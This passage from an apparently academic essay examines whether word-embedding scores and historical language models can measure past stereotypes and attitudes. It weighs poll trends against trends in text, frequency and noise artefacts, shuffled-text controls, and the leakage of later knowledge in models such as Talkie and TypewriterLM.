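All these comparisons test whether a score puts words in the right order at one date. Historians usually make a different claim, that a score rose or fell because attitudes changed. A score can put words in the right order even if it rose or fell for another reason. In this invented example, a survey asks how feminine three jobs are on a scale from 0 to 100, and a positive embedding score means that a job is closer to words for women.

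| Job | Survey, 1950 | Survey, 1990 | Score, 1950 | Score, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 90 | 80 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Teacher | 60 | 60 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Engineer | 10 | 30 | −0.06 | −0.08 |

The scores rank the jobs correctly in both years and correlate with the survey at 0.99 each time. But the survey gap between nurse and engineer shrinks from 80 points to 50, while the gap in the scores grows from 0.14 to 0.18. The changes in the scores correlate with the changes in the survey at −0.98. A correlation within one year doesn't depend on where zero is or how large the units are, so it can't detect an error that shifts every score by the same amount or stretches the whole scale. Such an error can create a false trend or hide a real one.

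Random error also affects measured changes more than rankings. Suppose that true beliefs about a set of words have a standard deviation of 10, and the scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 3. At one date, the correlation between the scores and the true beliefs is 0.96. If the beliefs then change by amounts with a standard deviation of 2, the measured changes contain the errors from both dates, and their correlation with the true changes is only 0.43.

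Real associations change little from one decade to the next compared with how much words differ from each other. Kozlowski and colleagues compared the positions of 50,000 words on seven axes related to class, and the correlation between consecutive decades was usually above 0.9. An embedding from the wrong decade might therefore match ratings from a single date almost as well as the right one. For example, if the 1950s embedding has a correlation of 0.6 with the 1958 ratings, and the 1940s embedding has a correlation of 0.9 with the 1950s embedding, we would expect the 1940s embedding to have a correlation of about 0.54 (0.9 × 0.6) with the ratings, as long as the differences between the two embeddings are unrelated to the ratings.

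In *Echoes of Culture*, Charlesworth and Cunningham found that people's implicit attitudes today correlate strongly with associations in books from across the past 200 years. Books written before any participant was born cannot record the participants' attitudes. Some preferences, such as for the rich over the poor, have probably just lasted a long time, but the result still shows that agreement with a survey is weak evidence of when an attitude was held.

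To test a trend, researchers need the same question repeated over many years. Garg and colleagues' comparison of 12 adjectives in 1933 and 1969 is one small example. *Word Embeddings as Historical Public Opinion Proxies, 1854–1955* (2026) uses a separate embedding of local American newspapers for each year. It places the words for each president on axes for approval and power, and reports strong correlations with presidential approval and the use of executive orders. But approval polls began only in the 1930s, so researchers can use them to check at most about the last fifth of the series. The study also cannot separate changes in public attitudes from changes in journalistic style.

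### Seventy years of polls

The best record of changing gender stereotypes is *Gender Stereotypes Have Changed* (Eagly, Nater and colleagues, 2019), which combined 16 nationally representative American polls from 1946 to 2018, with 30,093 respondents in total. Respondents said whether a trait was more true of women, more true of men or equally true of both. The researchers sorted the traits into communion (concern for others, such as "affectionate"), agency (drive and self-assertion, such as "ambitious") and competence (such as "intelligent").

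Among people who saw a difference between women and men, the share who thought women more communal rose from 54% in 1946 to 83% in 1989 and 97% in 2018. Views of agency showed no significant trend, and men were still seen as more agentic. Views of competence shifted in women's favor. Among people who saw a difference in intelligence, the share who thought women more intelligent rose from 34% in 1946 to 65% in 2018.

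These percentages leave out everyone who answered "equal", which makes opinion look more divided than it was. According to the University of Bern's *Intercultural knowledge*, 9% of all respondents in 2018 thought women were more intelligent, 5% thought men were, and the rest saw no difference.

Studies of text have produced results that differ from the polls. Boutyline, Arseniev-Koehler and Cornell (2023), in *School, Studying, and Smarts*, trained embeddings on 200 million words of American print from 1930 to 2009. Over that period, school and studying became more closely associated with women, but intelligence with men. The table compares these results with the polls and with two of the studies described earlier.

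| | Polls, 1946–2018 | Bhatia and Bhatia, 1910s–1990s | Boutyline and colleagues, 1930–2009 | Garg and colleagues, from 1960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communal or feminine traits | Towards women | Towards men | No change | Not tested separately |
| Agentic or masculine traits | No clear trend | No clear trend | No change | Not tested separately |
| Competence or intelligence | Towards women | No clear trend | Towards men | Towards women |

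Polls and text agree only on agency, where neither changed much. This agreement is weak support for the method, because a score that could not detect change at all would give the same result. Where the polls did change, one text study found a trend in the same direction, two found no trend, and two found a trend in the opposite direction.

Part of the conflict may come from the polls. The 1946 poll on communion asked who was more unselfish, more polite and better at handling people. The 2018 poll asked who was more affectionate, compassionate, sensitive and emotional, so the rise from 54% to 97% compares different traits. Pollsters also switched from home visits to telephone calls and then to online panels. When Eagly and colleagues adjusted for this, the trends for communion and intelligence were no longer statistically significant, though the broader trend for competence was. Pollsters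 asked about intelligence in 1946 and not again until 1989. Women were steadily ahead from then on, so the whole trend depends on the 1946 poll.

Other surveys give different results from these polls. Bhatia and Bhatia cite a 2017 study by Donnelly and Twenge of how women rate themselves on the Bem Sex Role Inventory. Over about three decades, women's scores for feminine traits fell and their scores for masculine traits stayed the same. Bhatia and Bhatia found a similar pattern in text, using some words from the same inventory. But women's descriptions of themselves are not the same as a society's stereotype of women, and another study found that stereotypes hardly changed between 1983 and 2014.

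Social role theory doesn't settle the matter either. It led Bhatia and Bhatia to expect the opposite of what the polls show for feminine traits, but Eagly's team used it to explain the polls, noting that many of women's new jobs were in education, health care and other work that requires social skills.

### Why text and polls might diverge

Authors are not typical of the public, but differences in education or sex do not seem to explain why the scores and the polls show different trends. Kozlowski and colleagues limit their own conclusions to a "literary public", a fairly elite group whose books reached many readers. If authors differed from other people mainly in education, educated poll respondents should show different trends from the rest. Eagly and colleagues compared respondents by education, sex, age, race, marriage and employment, and found the rises in communion and competence in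 every group. Women were more likely than men to call women competent, so a mostly male set of authors could make the scores less favourable to women at every date, but that would not reverse the trend.

Print may also lag behind opinion. A book published in 1975 may express views its author formed in 1945. A lag could explain why a text score stays flat while polls move, but it doesn't explain well why the two would move in opposite directions. It would explain the scores for feminine traits only if the public had been linking those traits less with women before 1946 and then changed course, and no polls exist to test that.

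People may not tell pollsters what they really think. Charlesworth and colleagues note that respondents in later surveys were reluctant to report stereotypes, especially negative ones. In Eagly's polls, though, the trends for communion and competence remained after the researchers adjusted for the share of "equal" answers and, separately, for how likeable each trait was. If people had credited women with likeable traits out of politeness, women should have gained most on those traits, but the trends were about the same for likeable and unlikeable ones.

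The polls and the text could also both be right, because they measure different things. The polls count how many people rate women as more communal than men, but not by how much. Suppose that in 1946, 54 out of 100 people thought women were more communal by 10 points and the other 46 thought men were more communal by 2. The average gap is 4.5 points in favour of women. If in 2018, 97 put women ahead by 3 points and 3 put men ahead by 3, the average gap is only 2.8. The share who choose women nearly doubles while the stereotype weakens. Nobody knows whether this happened, because the polls did not ask about the size of the difference.

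Finally, how writers describe people can differ from what they believe about them, because writers tend to mention what is unusual and leave out what readers will assume. If everyone takes it for granted that women are affectionate, a novelist has more reason to point out an affectionate man. The word "affectionate" would then move towards men in the embedding, even though the belief had not weakened. This could explain why feminine traits moved in opposite directions in text and in polls, but the same explanation could easily be given for any mismatch, so it needs evidence from the sentences themselves.

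There is a hint of such evidence for intelligence. Boutyline and colleagues found that words for unintelligence moved towards men, as words for intelligence did. If writers had come to think men cleverer, we would expect words for stupidity to move away from men. Writers may instead have begun to discuss men's intelligence more often, whether they were calling men smart or stupid. A researcher could check by subtracting the gender score for "stupid" from the score for "smart" in each decade, which would remove any shift that the two words share.

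## Which of the trends could be artefacts?

Text and polls disagree about feminine traits, and one possible reason is that the scores moved for reasons unrelated to stereotypes. A word's vector depends partly on how common the word is and partly on chance. The mix of books in an archive and the choice of seed words also affect the scores. The clearest way to expose an artefact is to remove what a method is supposed to measure and then run the method anyway, because any result that remains must come from something else.

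### Gender bias in scrambled text

For *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2022) put all 1.7 billion words of the English Wikipedia in random order. "Nurse" then appears as often as before, but its neighbours are random, so the text no longer associates it with women or men. They shuffled the text five times, trained embeddings on each version and averaged the gender scores, which they calculated with the same cosine difference as WEAT.

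Common words came out closer to the male seed words, and the lean grew with frequency, although no group of words should have leaned towards either gender if the scores depended only on context. For words with more than about 10,000 occurrences, the lean was large compared with the spread of the scores. This happened with both word2vec and GloVe, another popular program for making embeddings. GloVe also put rare words closer to the female seed words. The unscrambled Wikipedia had given similar results, which a researcher could easily have taken for a fact about how people write.

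The likely cause is that the male seed words are more common. "He" appears 11.8 million times in this text and "she" 3.5 million times. A related study, *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (Valentini, Sosa and colleagues, 2023), suggests how the effect develops during training. After one pass through scrambled text, the vectors of rare words have probably moved little from their starting positions, while the program has adjusted those of common words many times. By the end of training, frequency accounts for more of the variation between vectors than anything else, and common words have similar vectors. The similarity of two words depended on their frequencies in all 78 combinations of program and settings that the study tested.

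They also tested the effect on ordinary text by deleting sentences containing "he" at random until the word appeared a million, 100,000 or 10,000 times instead of nearly 12 million. The remaining sentences used "he" in the same kinds of context as before, and "she" lost only a few occurrences. Yet when "he" was rare enough, GloVe scored "war" and "battle" as more female than "hostess", and "lioness" as more male than "wrestler". Word2vec did better, because only the common words moved towards "she" as "he" became rarer. The results were similar when they changed the frequency of "european" in a comparison with "african", or of "poor" in a comparison with "rich".

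Garg and colleagues' main historical results come from word2vec, so the milder effect applies to them. It could still create a false trend if the balance between "he" and "she" changed over time. The balance probably did change, since Valentini and colleagues cite a study by Twenge and colleagues that links pronoun use in American books to women's status between 1900 and 2008. In Garg's data, the score for an evenly split occupation moved towards men between the 1930s and the 1950s and had moved back by the 1990s. We would expect this pattern if "he" had become relatively more common after the war and less common later. A researcher could check by scrambling the words within each decade and recalculating the scores. Scrambling preserves each decade's word frequencies, so any trend that remained would be an artefact.

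### Counting neighbours directly

Another remedy is to do without the embedding. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance, the same quantity that fills the table in Hamilton and colleagues' simplest method. The gender score is then

PMI(x, A) − PMI(x, B) = log [ P(x | A) / P(x | B) ]

where A is the list of female words, B is the list of male words, and P(x | A) is the probability of finding the word x near a word from A. The overall frequency of x cancels out, and dividing by the frequency of each list takes care of the imbalance between "he" and "she".

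Suppose "nurse" appears near 3,500 of the 3.5 million uses of "she" and near 2,360 of the 11.8 million uses of "he". The probabilities are 0.1% and 0.02%, so the score is log 5, or about 1.6. If "he" became ten times rarer but writers used it in the same way, "nurse" would appear near it 236 times, and the score would still be log 5.

On the scrambled Wikipedia, this score did not clearly depend on word frequency, though it leaned slightly towards men at every frequency. It is noisy for rare words, a serious drawback for a decade with little surviving text. It also misses indirect associations. If writers call nurses "caring" and women "caring" but never mention the two together, an embedding may place "nurse" and "woman" closer together, while the direct count stays at zero.

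Direct counts can also show which associations don't depend on an embedding. In *Decomposing Implicit Bias in Distributional Semantic Models*, Apsel and Jones repeated the ten tests from Caliskan and colleagues' WEAT paper on 67 million words of web text, replacing cosine similarity with a version of PMI that sets negative values to zero. Nine of the ten associations were statistically significant, including all three about gender. The exception was the association of mental illness with words such as "temporary", which appeared only when they measured how far two words share the same neighbours. The gender stereotypes are therefore present in modern text, not created by embeddings, but this doesn't show that they weakened over the past century.

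### Rare names that looked disliked

Frequency can also make a false result look well supported. Van Loon and colleagues used WEAT to measure anti-Black bias in 1.12 billion tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas. For each area, they compared how close typically Black and typically White first names were to pleasant and unpleasant words. They then checked whether the scores predicted five other measures of racial attitudes or segregation. All five relationships were statistically significant, even after the usual adjustments for poverty, education, population, rural households and region.

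The table shows the relationships as standardised coefficients, which equal ordinary correlations when there are no controls.

| Controls | Implicit bias (IAT) | Feeling warmer towards White people | Racial resentment | Opposition to affirmative action | Residential segregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 0.23 | −0.19 | −0.23 | −0.19 |
| Usual controls | 0.22 | 0.14 | −0.10 | −0.18 | −0.12 |
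| Black share of population | 0.12 | 0.16 | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Black share of names | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

The last row adjusts for how many of the names in an area's tweets were typically Black, and none of its coefficients is statistically significant. The researchers explain this by word frequency. People use positive words more often than negative ones, and embeddings tend to put rare words near other rare words, so a rare name ends up closer to unpleasant words. Where few Black Americans live, people tweet fewer typically Black names, so the WEAT score rises even if nobody writes anything hostile.

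Three of the original correlations had the wrong sign: areas with more racial resentment, more opposition to affirmative action and more segregation had lower anti-Black scores. A researcher who checked only the first two outcomes would have found two correlations of 0.23 in the expected direction, but those outcomes correlate with each other at 0.89, so the two results were hardly independent.

Differences in who answered the questions may explain some of the conflicting signs. The two bias measures average everyone who took the test, including Black respondents, while the measures of resentment and opposition to affirmative action include only White respondents. If Black respondents show less bias against Black people, areas with many Black residents would have lower average bias for that reason alone. These areas also have lower WEAT scores because Black names are common there, so WEAT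 scores and average bias would be positively correlated.

Name frequency explains some of the results better than others. The coefficient for segregation is −0.12 with either the usual controls or the control for names, but it is significant only with the usual controls. With 214 areas, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.13 to be significant, so the study could have missed a weak real relationship. But the result for implicit bias, which looked like the best evidence for the method, nearly disappears with the control for names.

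Van Loon and colleagues trained and averaged five embeddings for each area, but this did not prevent the problem because all five tended to put rare names near unpleasant words. They recommend measuring the frequency of the seed words and controlling for it. Valentini and colleagues suggest choosing two lists with similar average frequencies, or duplicating documents until the lists are balanced, though this is hard for many words at once.

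Apsel and Jones's direct counts are weaker evidence against an artefact in the racial tests than in the gender tests. White names scored higher than Black names for both pleasant and unpleasant words. The measure gives a score of zero to any pair of words that never appear together, which happens more often with rare names. Suppose White names score 3.0 for pleasant words and 2.7 for unpleasant ones, and Black names score half as much on both because they are rarer. The gap between pleasant and unpleasant is then 0.30 for White names and 0.15 for Black names, so the test would show a bias against Black names even though the ratio of pleasant to unpleasant scores is the same for both groups.

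### Words that seem to move when nothing has changed

Random noise can also look like historical change. Hamilton and colleagues used their embeddings to propose two laws of meaning change: common words change more slowly than rare ones (the law of conformity), and words with many meanings change faster than other words of the same frequency (the law of innovation).

In *Outta Control*, Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2017) tested these laws on text in which no change could have happened. They took five-word passages from English fiction in Google Books, 10 million for each year of the twentieth century, and shuffled them between decades. Each passage kept its words in order, so "nurse" still had its real neighbours, but every "decade" contained a similar mixture of passages from the whole century. As a second control, they drew 30 random samples from the passages for 1999 alone.

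Words still seemed to change between the shuffled decades, though less than in the real ones. A short calculation shows why this is unavoidable. If x and y are two vectors for the same word, trained on separate random samples of the same text and scaled to length 1, then

average of (1 − cos(x, y)) = sum of the variances of the vector's entries

A variance can't be negative, so any randomness gives a positive distance. If each of 300 entries has a standard deviation of 0.02, the expected distance is 300 × 0.02², or 0.12, even if the word means the same thing in both samples.

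Rare words have more of this noise. Suppose 4% of a word's uses have a medical term next to them. In 100 uses we would expect the term about 4 times, give or take 2, an error of 50%. In 10,000 uses we would expect it 400 times, give or take 20, an error of 5%. Rare words therefore seem to change faster even if all words are equally stable. The correlation between frequency and measured change was −0.748 in the real decades and −0.747 in the shuffled decades.

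Dubossarsky and colleagues concluded that a word's frequency probably does affect meaning change, but much less than Hamilton's team had claimed. They also found that a word's number of meanings explained very little once they took frequency into account.

In *Word Embeddings*, Rettenmeier (2020) repeated the test of the law of conformity on COHA, the balanced American collection. He trained 32 embeddings for each decade, then aligned and averaged them to reduce the effect of randomness in training. The table gives the percentage of variation in measured change that word frequency explains.

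| Text and vectors | Real decades | Shuffled decades |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction, table compressed by singular value decomposition | 67% | 56% |
| Fiction, uncompressed PMI table | 8% | 0% |
| COHA, one word2vec run | 30% | 7% |
| COHA, average of 32 word2vec runs | 31% | 0% |
| COHA, one GloVe run | 61% | 45% |
| COHA, average of 32 GloVe runs | 62% | 25% |

Rettenmeier considers the law of conformity confirmed, since frequency explains far more of the variation in how much words change in the real decades than in the shuffled ones. Averaging over runs helped, but a single word2vec run already shows a gap of 23 percentage points, so most of the disagreement with Dubossarsky's team must come from the different text and type of vectors. The law is probably real for word2vec, but a result from compressed tables or GloVe could be largely false.

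Shuffling passages between decades is itself a flawed control, because it could overstate the noise for the words whose meanings changed most. *A Wind of Change* (2019), a comparison of methods for detecting changes in meaning, points out that a word whose meaning changed has both its old and new meanings in every shuffled period. "Gay", for example, would mean both "cheerful" and "homosexual" in all of them. Such a word has more varied neighbours than a word with one meaning, so its vector may differ more between the shuffled periods. *Time-Out* (2019) adds the opposite kind of test, in which researchers create an artificial change in the text and check whether a method detects it.

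These results matter less for stereotype scores than for measures of how far a word has moved. Noise always increases the apparent distance, but it is as likely to push the word towards "man" as towards "woman", and much of this effect cancels in an average over many occupations. It doesn't cancel in a list of the ten closest traits, or in a count of how many traits on the list have changed.

Shuffled decades could also give stereotype studies better error bars. If a researcher calculates the same score in each shuffled decade, the differences between the results show how much the score varies with the choice of text and the randomness of training. Garg and colleagues' error bars leave out both sources of variation. But researchers need both kinds of shuffling, because shuffling passages between decades also evens out word frequencies and so can't reveal a false trend caused by "she" becoming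 more common.

| Control | What stays the same | What it removes | What a remaining effect suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scramble the words within each decade | How often each word appears in each decade | All associations between words | Frequency is distorting the score |
| Shuffle passages between decades | Associations within each passage | All differences between periods | Noise looks like historical change |

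### When the mix of books changes

Neither kind of shuffling can show whether a trend comes from a change in what libraries collected or publishers printed. Shuffling passages between decades gives every decade the same mix of novels, sermons and chemistry textbooks. If the real decades have different mixes, they will differ more than the shuffled ones, and the researcher will count the extra difference as real change. The text did change, but this can happen without any change in writers' attitudes.

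Suppose "nurse" scores 0.60 towards women in fiction and 0.20 in technical books, and neither score changes over time. If 80% of the uses of "nurse" come from fiction in the early period, the average score is 0.52. If fiction's share later falls to 40%, the average falls to 0.36, and a graph would seem to show the stereotype losing almost a third of its strength. An embedding doesn't calculate a simple average like this, but its score would move in a similar direction.

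Google Books is vulnerable to this problem, as the scientific terms in Hamilton and colleagues' list of changing words showed. Dubossarsky and colleagues took equal samples from every year so that years with more publications would not dominate. This corrects for the amount of text but not its type, although they also used only fiction, which helps with that. But fiction gives a partial view of stereotypes, because it shows how novelists portrayed nurses and leaves out the newspapers and textbooks that people also read.

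A trend that appears in both Google Books and the smaller, balanced COHA is more convincing than one that appears in only one of them, because the two corpora have different weaknesses. Researchers could also train separate embeddings on fiction and nonfiction. If the trend appears in both, a change in the mix of fiction and nonfiction can't fully explain it.

### Training again and choosing other words

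Two embeddings trained on the same text with the same settings can give a word different neighbours. Rettenmeier, who trained more than 10,000 models to study this, recommends doing at least five runs and reporting how much the results vary. Maria Antoniak and David Mimno had proposed in 2018 training many embeddings, running the whole analysis on each and averaging the results. Researchers can also train each embedding on a random sample of the documents, with repeats allowed. The variation then shows how much a finding depends on a few particular books, which matters when only some of a period's books survive.

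Averaging over several runs makes results steadier but not necessarily more accurate. Rettenmeier tested the methods on English, German, Latin and Swedish words that experts had ranked by how much their meanings had changed. A single word2vec run had an average correlation of 0.487 with the experts' rankings. Averaging the results of 32 runs gave 0.491, and averaging the vectors gave 0.483. The amount of text seemed to matter far more. His best model overall had a correlation of 0.679 for German, but only 0.356 for English, which had less than a tenth as much text.

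Changing the seed words can alter a result more than retraining does. Three of Apsel and Jones's ten tests compare White and Black names with pleasant and unpleasant words, using slightly different lists. When measured by shared neighbours, the effect size was 0.91 with the longest list of names. It was 0.54 with a different, shorter list of names and the same pleasant and unpleasant words. With that shorter list and fewer pleasant and unpleasant words, the effect reversed, to −0.18. Only the 0.91 result was statistically significant. The effect sizes from direct counts varied less, at 0.92, 0.82 and 0.63.

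*Anchoring race* (2026) compares several kinds of seed words for race and finds that names from sub-Saharan Africa and Europe gave more stable axes than other kinds of names, and agreed best with human ratings. Axes built from American names generalised less well. But a historian of American racism wants to compare Black and White Americans, so African names can't simply replace American ones. An axis between African and European names may be more stable partly because it also measures the difference between two continents.

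The two sides of a comparison can also contribute unequally to the result. The association between gender and careers had the largest effect size in Apsel and Jones's direct counts, at 1.67. But men's names were equally associated with career words and family words (p = 0.91), and the whole effect came from women's names, which were much closer to family words. Summarizing this as "men are associated with careers and women with families" would be wrong. Scoring men and women separately, as Jones, Amin and colleagues did in their historical study, prevents this mistake.

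### Which published trends are most at risk

The fall in hostile words around Asian surnames deserves the most suspicion. The number of Asian Americans grew over the same period. If their surnames became more common in print, the artefact that misled van Loon's team could have moved them away from rare, unpleasant words without any change in what writers thought. The rise in hostility around the Second World War is harder to explain this way, and the match with changes in student surveys between 1933 and 1969 is evidence of a real improvement. But that match is based on 12 adjectives, and controlling for the frequency of the surnames would be a much better test.

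The evidence for a growing link between Islam and terrorism in the *New York Times* has a similar weakness. After September 11, 2001, the newspaper presumably used words for both more often, and common words tend to have similar vectors. Counting how often the words appear together could show how much of the increase is an artefact, because newspapers provide plenty of text and the words often appear in the same sentence.

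Claims about how quickly stereotypes change are also doubtful. In Charlesworth, Caliskan and Banaji's study, only about a third of a group's top ten traits lasted a decade, but small errors can change which traits make the top ten. To interpret the figure, we would need to know how many of the ten traits would remain if we trained a second embedding on a different sample from the same decade. If only four did, most of the apparent turnover would be noise.

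The same team found that the correlation between men's and women's associations rose from 0.74 in 1800 to 0.94 in 1990, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, for a similar reason. Google Books has far less text from around 1800. If the true correlation had always been 0.94, noise would only have to lower the early figure by about a fifth to create the whole trend. Noise could also explain some of the abrupt breaks that Garg's team found, especially since the dates of the breaks varied with the choice of words and vectors.

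The flat trend in negativity towards stigmatised groups is more trustworthy than the level of negativity. The trend stayed flat when Charlesworth and Hatzenbuehler controlled for the frequency of some of the group names, so changes in frequency probably aren't hiding a large improvement. But names that were rare throughout the century could have stayed close to unpleasant words because they were rare.

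The weakening link between gender and areas of life is the trend least likely to be an artefact. If "she" became more common relative to "he", many words might shift towards women at once, which would shrink the male lean of career words but increase the female lean of family words. Jones and colleagues found that both leans shrank, as did the female lean of the arts, so a general shift in one direction can't explain their results.

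A changing mix of books is a more serious rival explanation, because technical books with few stereotypes could weaken associations on both sides. But Bhatia and Bhatia also found a shrinking gap on career and family, using embeddings that draw at least partly on the balanced collection, so the changing mix is less likely to explain the whole decline. The size of the decline is less certain than its direction. The gap that Jones and colleagues measured fell by about two thirds over two centuries, and nobody can say how much it would have fallen if the share of each kind of book had stayed the same.

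## Can a language model trained only on old text stand in for people of the past?

An embedding trained on the books of 1910 can show whether "obedience" was close to "children", but it can't answer a question such as whether children should obey. In *Large Language Models based on historical text could offer informative tools*, Varnum, Baumard and colleagues (2024) proposed training a language model on the writing of a past society, then giving it the surveys and experiments that psychologists give to living people. Popular Science's *This AI thinks it’s the 1800s* quotes their claim that, in principle, the answers of these "faux individuals" can reflect how people in past societies thought.

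In an interview for Scientific American's *Could AI Ghosts of Ancient Civilizations Help Us Connect with Bygone Cultures?*, Michael Varnum cites a study that repeated 70 large survey experiments with participants simulated by ChatGPT. The results correlated at about 0.9 with those of real people. But this comparison was possible only because real people had taken the same surveys.

Varnum accepts that surviving texts come mostly from the educated. He suggests weighting a model's answers using what psychologists know about the effects of social class today. This assumes that class shaped opinions in ancient Rome much as it does now, an assumption a historian might want to test.

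### Asking a modern model to pretend

Telling an ordinary chatbot that the year is 1913 would be much cheaper than training a model only on old text, but prompting may not remove the chatbot's modern style. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914 and asked it to continue them in the same style. They then used a model trained to date American prose to estimate when each text was written. The estimates peaked in the early twentieth century for real passages but in the twenty-first for GPT-4o's continuations. Showing GPT-4o twenty sample passages instead of one did not help.

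Fine-tuning a smaller version of GPT-4o on period prose worked better, but experts could still often pick out the real text. In another test, the researchers showed expert readers four answers to the same question, one of them from a real period text. The readers picked the real text 56% of the time and the fine-tuned model's answer 30% of the time, compared with 25% for each if they had guessed at random. Up to a fifth of the answers from some models also contained anachronistic disclaimers such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that".

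Newer models imitate period style far better, but they still contain knowledge of later events. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue that no prompt can fully remove this knowledge. They compare the model to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement, who cannot forget the Second World War.

Modern attitudes are harder to spot than modern facts. Experts judging single answers in the 2025 study had to ask, "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough to be plausible for 1914?" They agreed about whether an answer was plausible 79% of the time. This is only moderate agreement, because most answers counted as plausible and the experts would often have agreed by chance.

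### Models with a cutoff date

In principle, historical language models avoid the problem because their developers leave later text out of the training data. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes the largest of the three models below. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues built TypewriterLM (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026), and Göttlich's team built Ranke-4B.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Cutoff |
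|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | End of 1930 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens, used about 2.6 times | 1913 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | Several versions, from 1913 to 1946 |

A model's outlook may be much older than its cutoff, the latest date in its training text. For Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, the historian Benjamin Breen asked Talkie 100 times what year it was, and the median answer was around 1860. In one reply, Buchanan was president and Lincoln was expected to succeed him. Surveying Talkie is therefore more like surveying a century of print than polling people in 1930. Embeddings trained on single decades are better at isolating a period. Comparing Ranke-4B's different cutoffs would help less, because each later version also learns from all the earlier text.

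Some text from after the cutoff also gets past the filters. Talkie can produce some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. To measure such leaks, Luo and colleagues asked several historical models about 1,744 events from 1700 onwards, and another language model marked the answers. Under the more lenient marking, Talkie's chat version gave correct information about 53.3% of the events before its cutoff and 0.9% of those after it. The figures for TypewriterLM's higher-scoring chat version were 20.3% and 0.6%.

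TypewriterLM's lower leakage figure is weak evidence that it leaks less, because the model recalls few events of any kind. Relative to how many events each model recalls from its own period, TypewriterLM leaked more than Talkie. But the percentages correspond to only about seven and nine events, too few to rank the models.

Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, one about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, to a cataloguing problem. Libraries may date every volume of a journal by the year the journal began, so a volume from the 1960s can pass a 1913 filter. Such volumes could bring in later opinions as well as later facts. The researchers warn that their test would miss leaked social values.

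### Teaching an old model to converse

A base model only continues text, so it needs post-training before anyone can interview it. Ordinary chat data would teach it modern facts, style and manners. Levine and colleagues instead built requests and answers from old reference works, such as etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. Next, they used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge Talkie's answers to new requests and trained Talkie to give more answers like those judged better. Finally, they fine-tuned Talkie on conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6.

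Talkie's developers acknowledge that feedback from a modern model "inevitably shapes talkie's behavior anachronistically". After this training, a smaller version wrote in listicles. The judge's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of five, but they don't report whether Talkie's opinions changed too.

The old reference works may also have changed Talkie. Breen thinks the etiquette manuals, one of them from 1859, made its conversation sound more late Victorian, although the base model contains plenty of information about the 1920s. Etiquette manuals prescribe behaviour, so if the chat version says that children must defer to their elders, the answer may reflect a manual rather than how most writers of the period treated the subject.

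TypewriterLM's developers used a stricter rule that required every content word in an answer to come from the pre-1913 passage behind it, and a program discarded answers that broke the rule. This keeps out modern vocabulary but protects less against modern attitudes. Modern models still ranked the answers for quality, and Claude Opus wrote the requests for the first 1,000 examples, which people then reviewed. If the ranking model scored milder passages higher, the rule would not prevent their selection.

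Göttlich and colleagues train and fine-tune Ranke-4B only on text from before each cutoff. According to SourcePulse's *history-llms*, their goal is "uncontaminated bootstrapping", which means changing as little as possible the value judgements the model learned in its initial training. That is the right goal for studying values. Checking whether they achieved it would require comparing the base and chat versions' answers to the same moral questions.

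### Why two kinds of test have different winners

Researchers can also study a base model without interviewing it, by measuring the probability it assigns to a given answer. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested models both ways. Their benchmark has 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930, including diaries, trial records, textbooks and novels. Many questions specify who is writing. For example, one question is how important Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, to be answered as the Indian nationalist historian Baman Das Basu would have in 1922. Basu credited Indians themselves. One of the wrong answers is a real passage from an 1882 government report that credits Macaulay.

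The researchers score likelihood by averaging the log probabilities that a model gives to the tokens of each answer, for the real answer and three to seven wrong ones. The answer with the highest average counts as the model's choice. This table shows the percentage of correct choices.

| Model | Filling gaps in a text | Passages for a given context | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, base | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
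| Talkie, chat version | 37.4 | 23.8 | 25.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned on period text | 36.2 | 14.9 | 34.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.6 | 9.5 | 37.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10.8 | 8.8 | 38.0 |

Talkie scores highest in every column. Guessing would be right between 12.5% and 25% of the time, depending on the number of wrong answers, so the unmodified Qwen models do worse than chance in the first two columns. Their low scores don't necessarily reflect less knowledge of the period, because the answers are long enough for style to affect their probability. A model trained on the web may assign a higher probability to a wrong answer in modern prose than to a right one in Victorian prose.

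Comparing Talkie with the fine-tuned Qwen model helps show how much of Talkie's lead comes from style. Training on period text brought Qwen close to Talkie at filling gaps, but it stayed well behind at choosing passages for a given context. Recognising what a particular kind of writer would say may therefore take more than familiarity with old prose, although Talkie's larger size could also explain the gap. The models are much closer on the Brier score, the researchers' preferred overall measure, which penalises a model for assigning the wrong probabilities. Scores range from 0.157 for Talkie to 0.163 for the unmodified 7B model, and lower is better.

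The results change completely when models write their own answers. Claude models then compare each answer with real and false ones. For passages that must fit a context, the researchers set the scale so that a real period passage scores 90 on average.

| Model | Filling gaps in a text | Passages for a given context | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, chat version | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
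| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |

GPT-6 Astra can usually match the style of a requested date to within four years, so the 2025 result for GPT-4o no longer describes the best models. But it still exaggerates the differences between past and present. It puts "thee" and "thou" into novels that wouldn't have used them, and its female characters can be too pious. This is a particular problem for measuring values, because a model that exaggerates Victorian piety could easily exaggerate Victorian obedience too, which would make later change look larger than it was.

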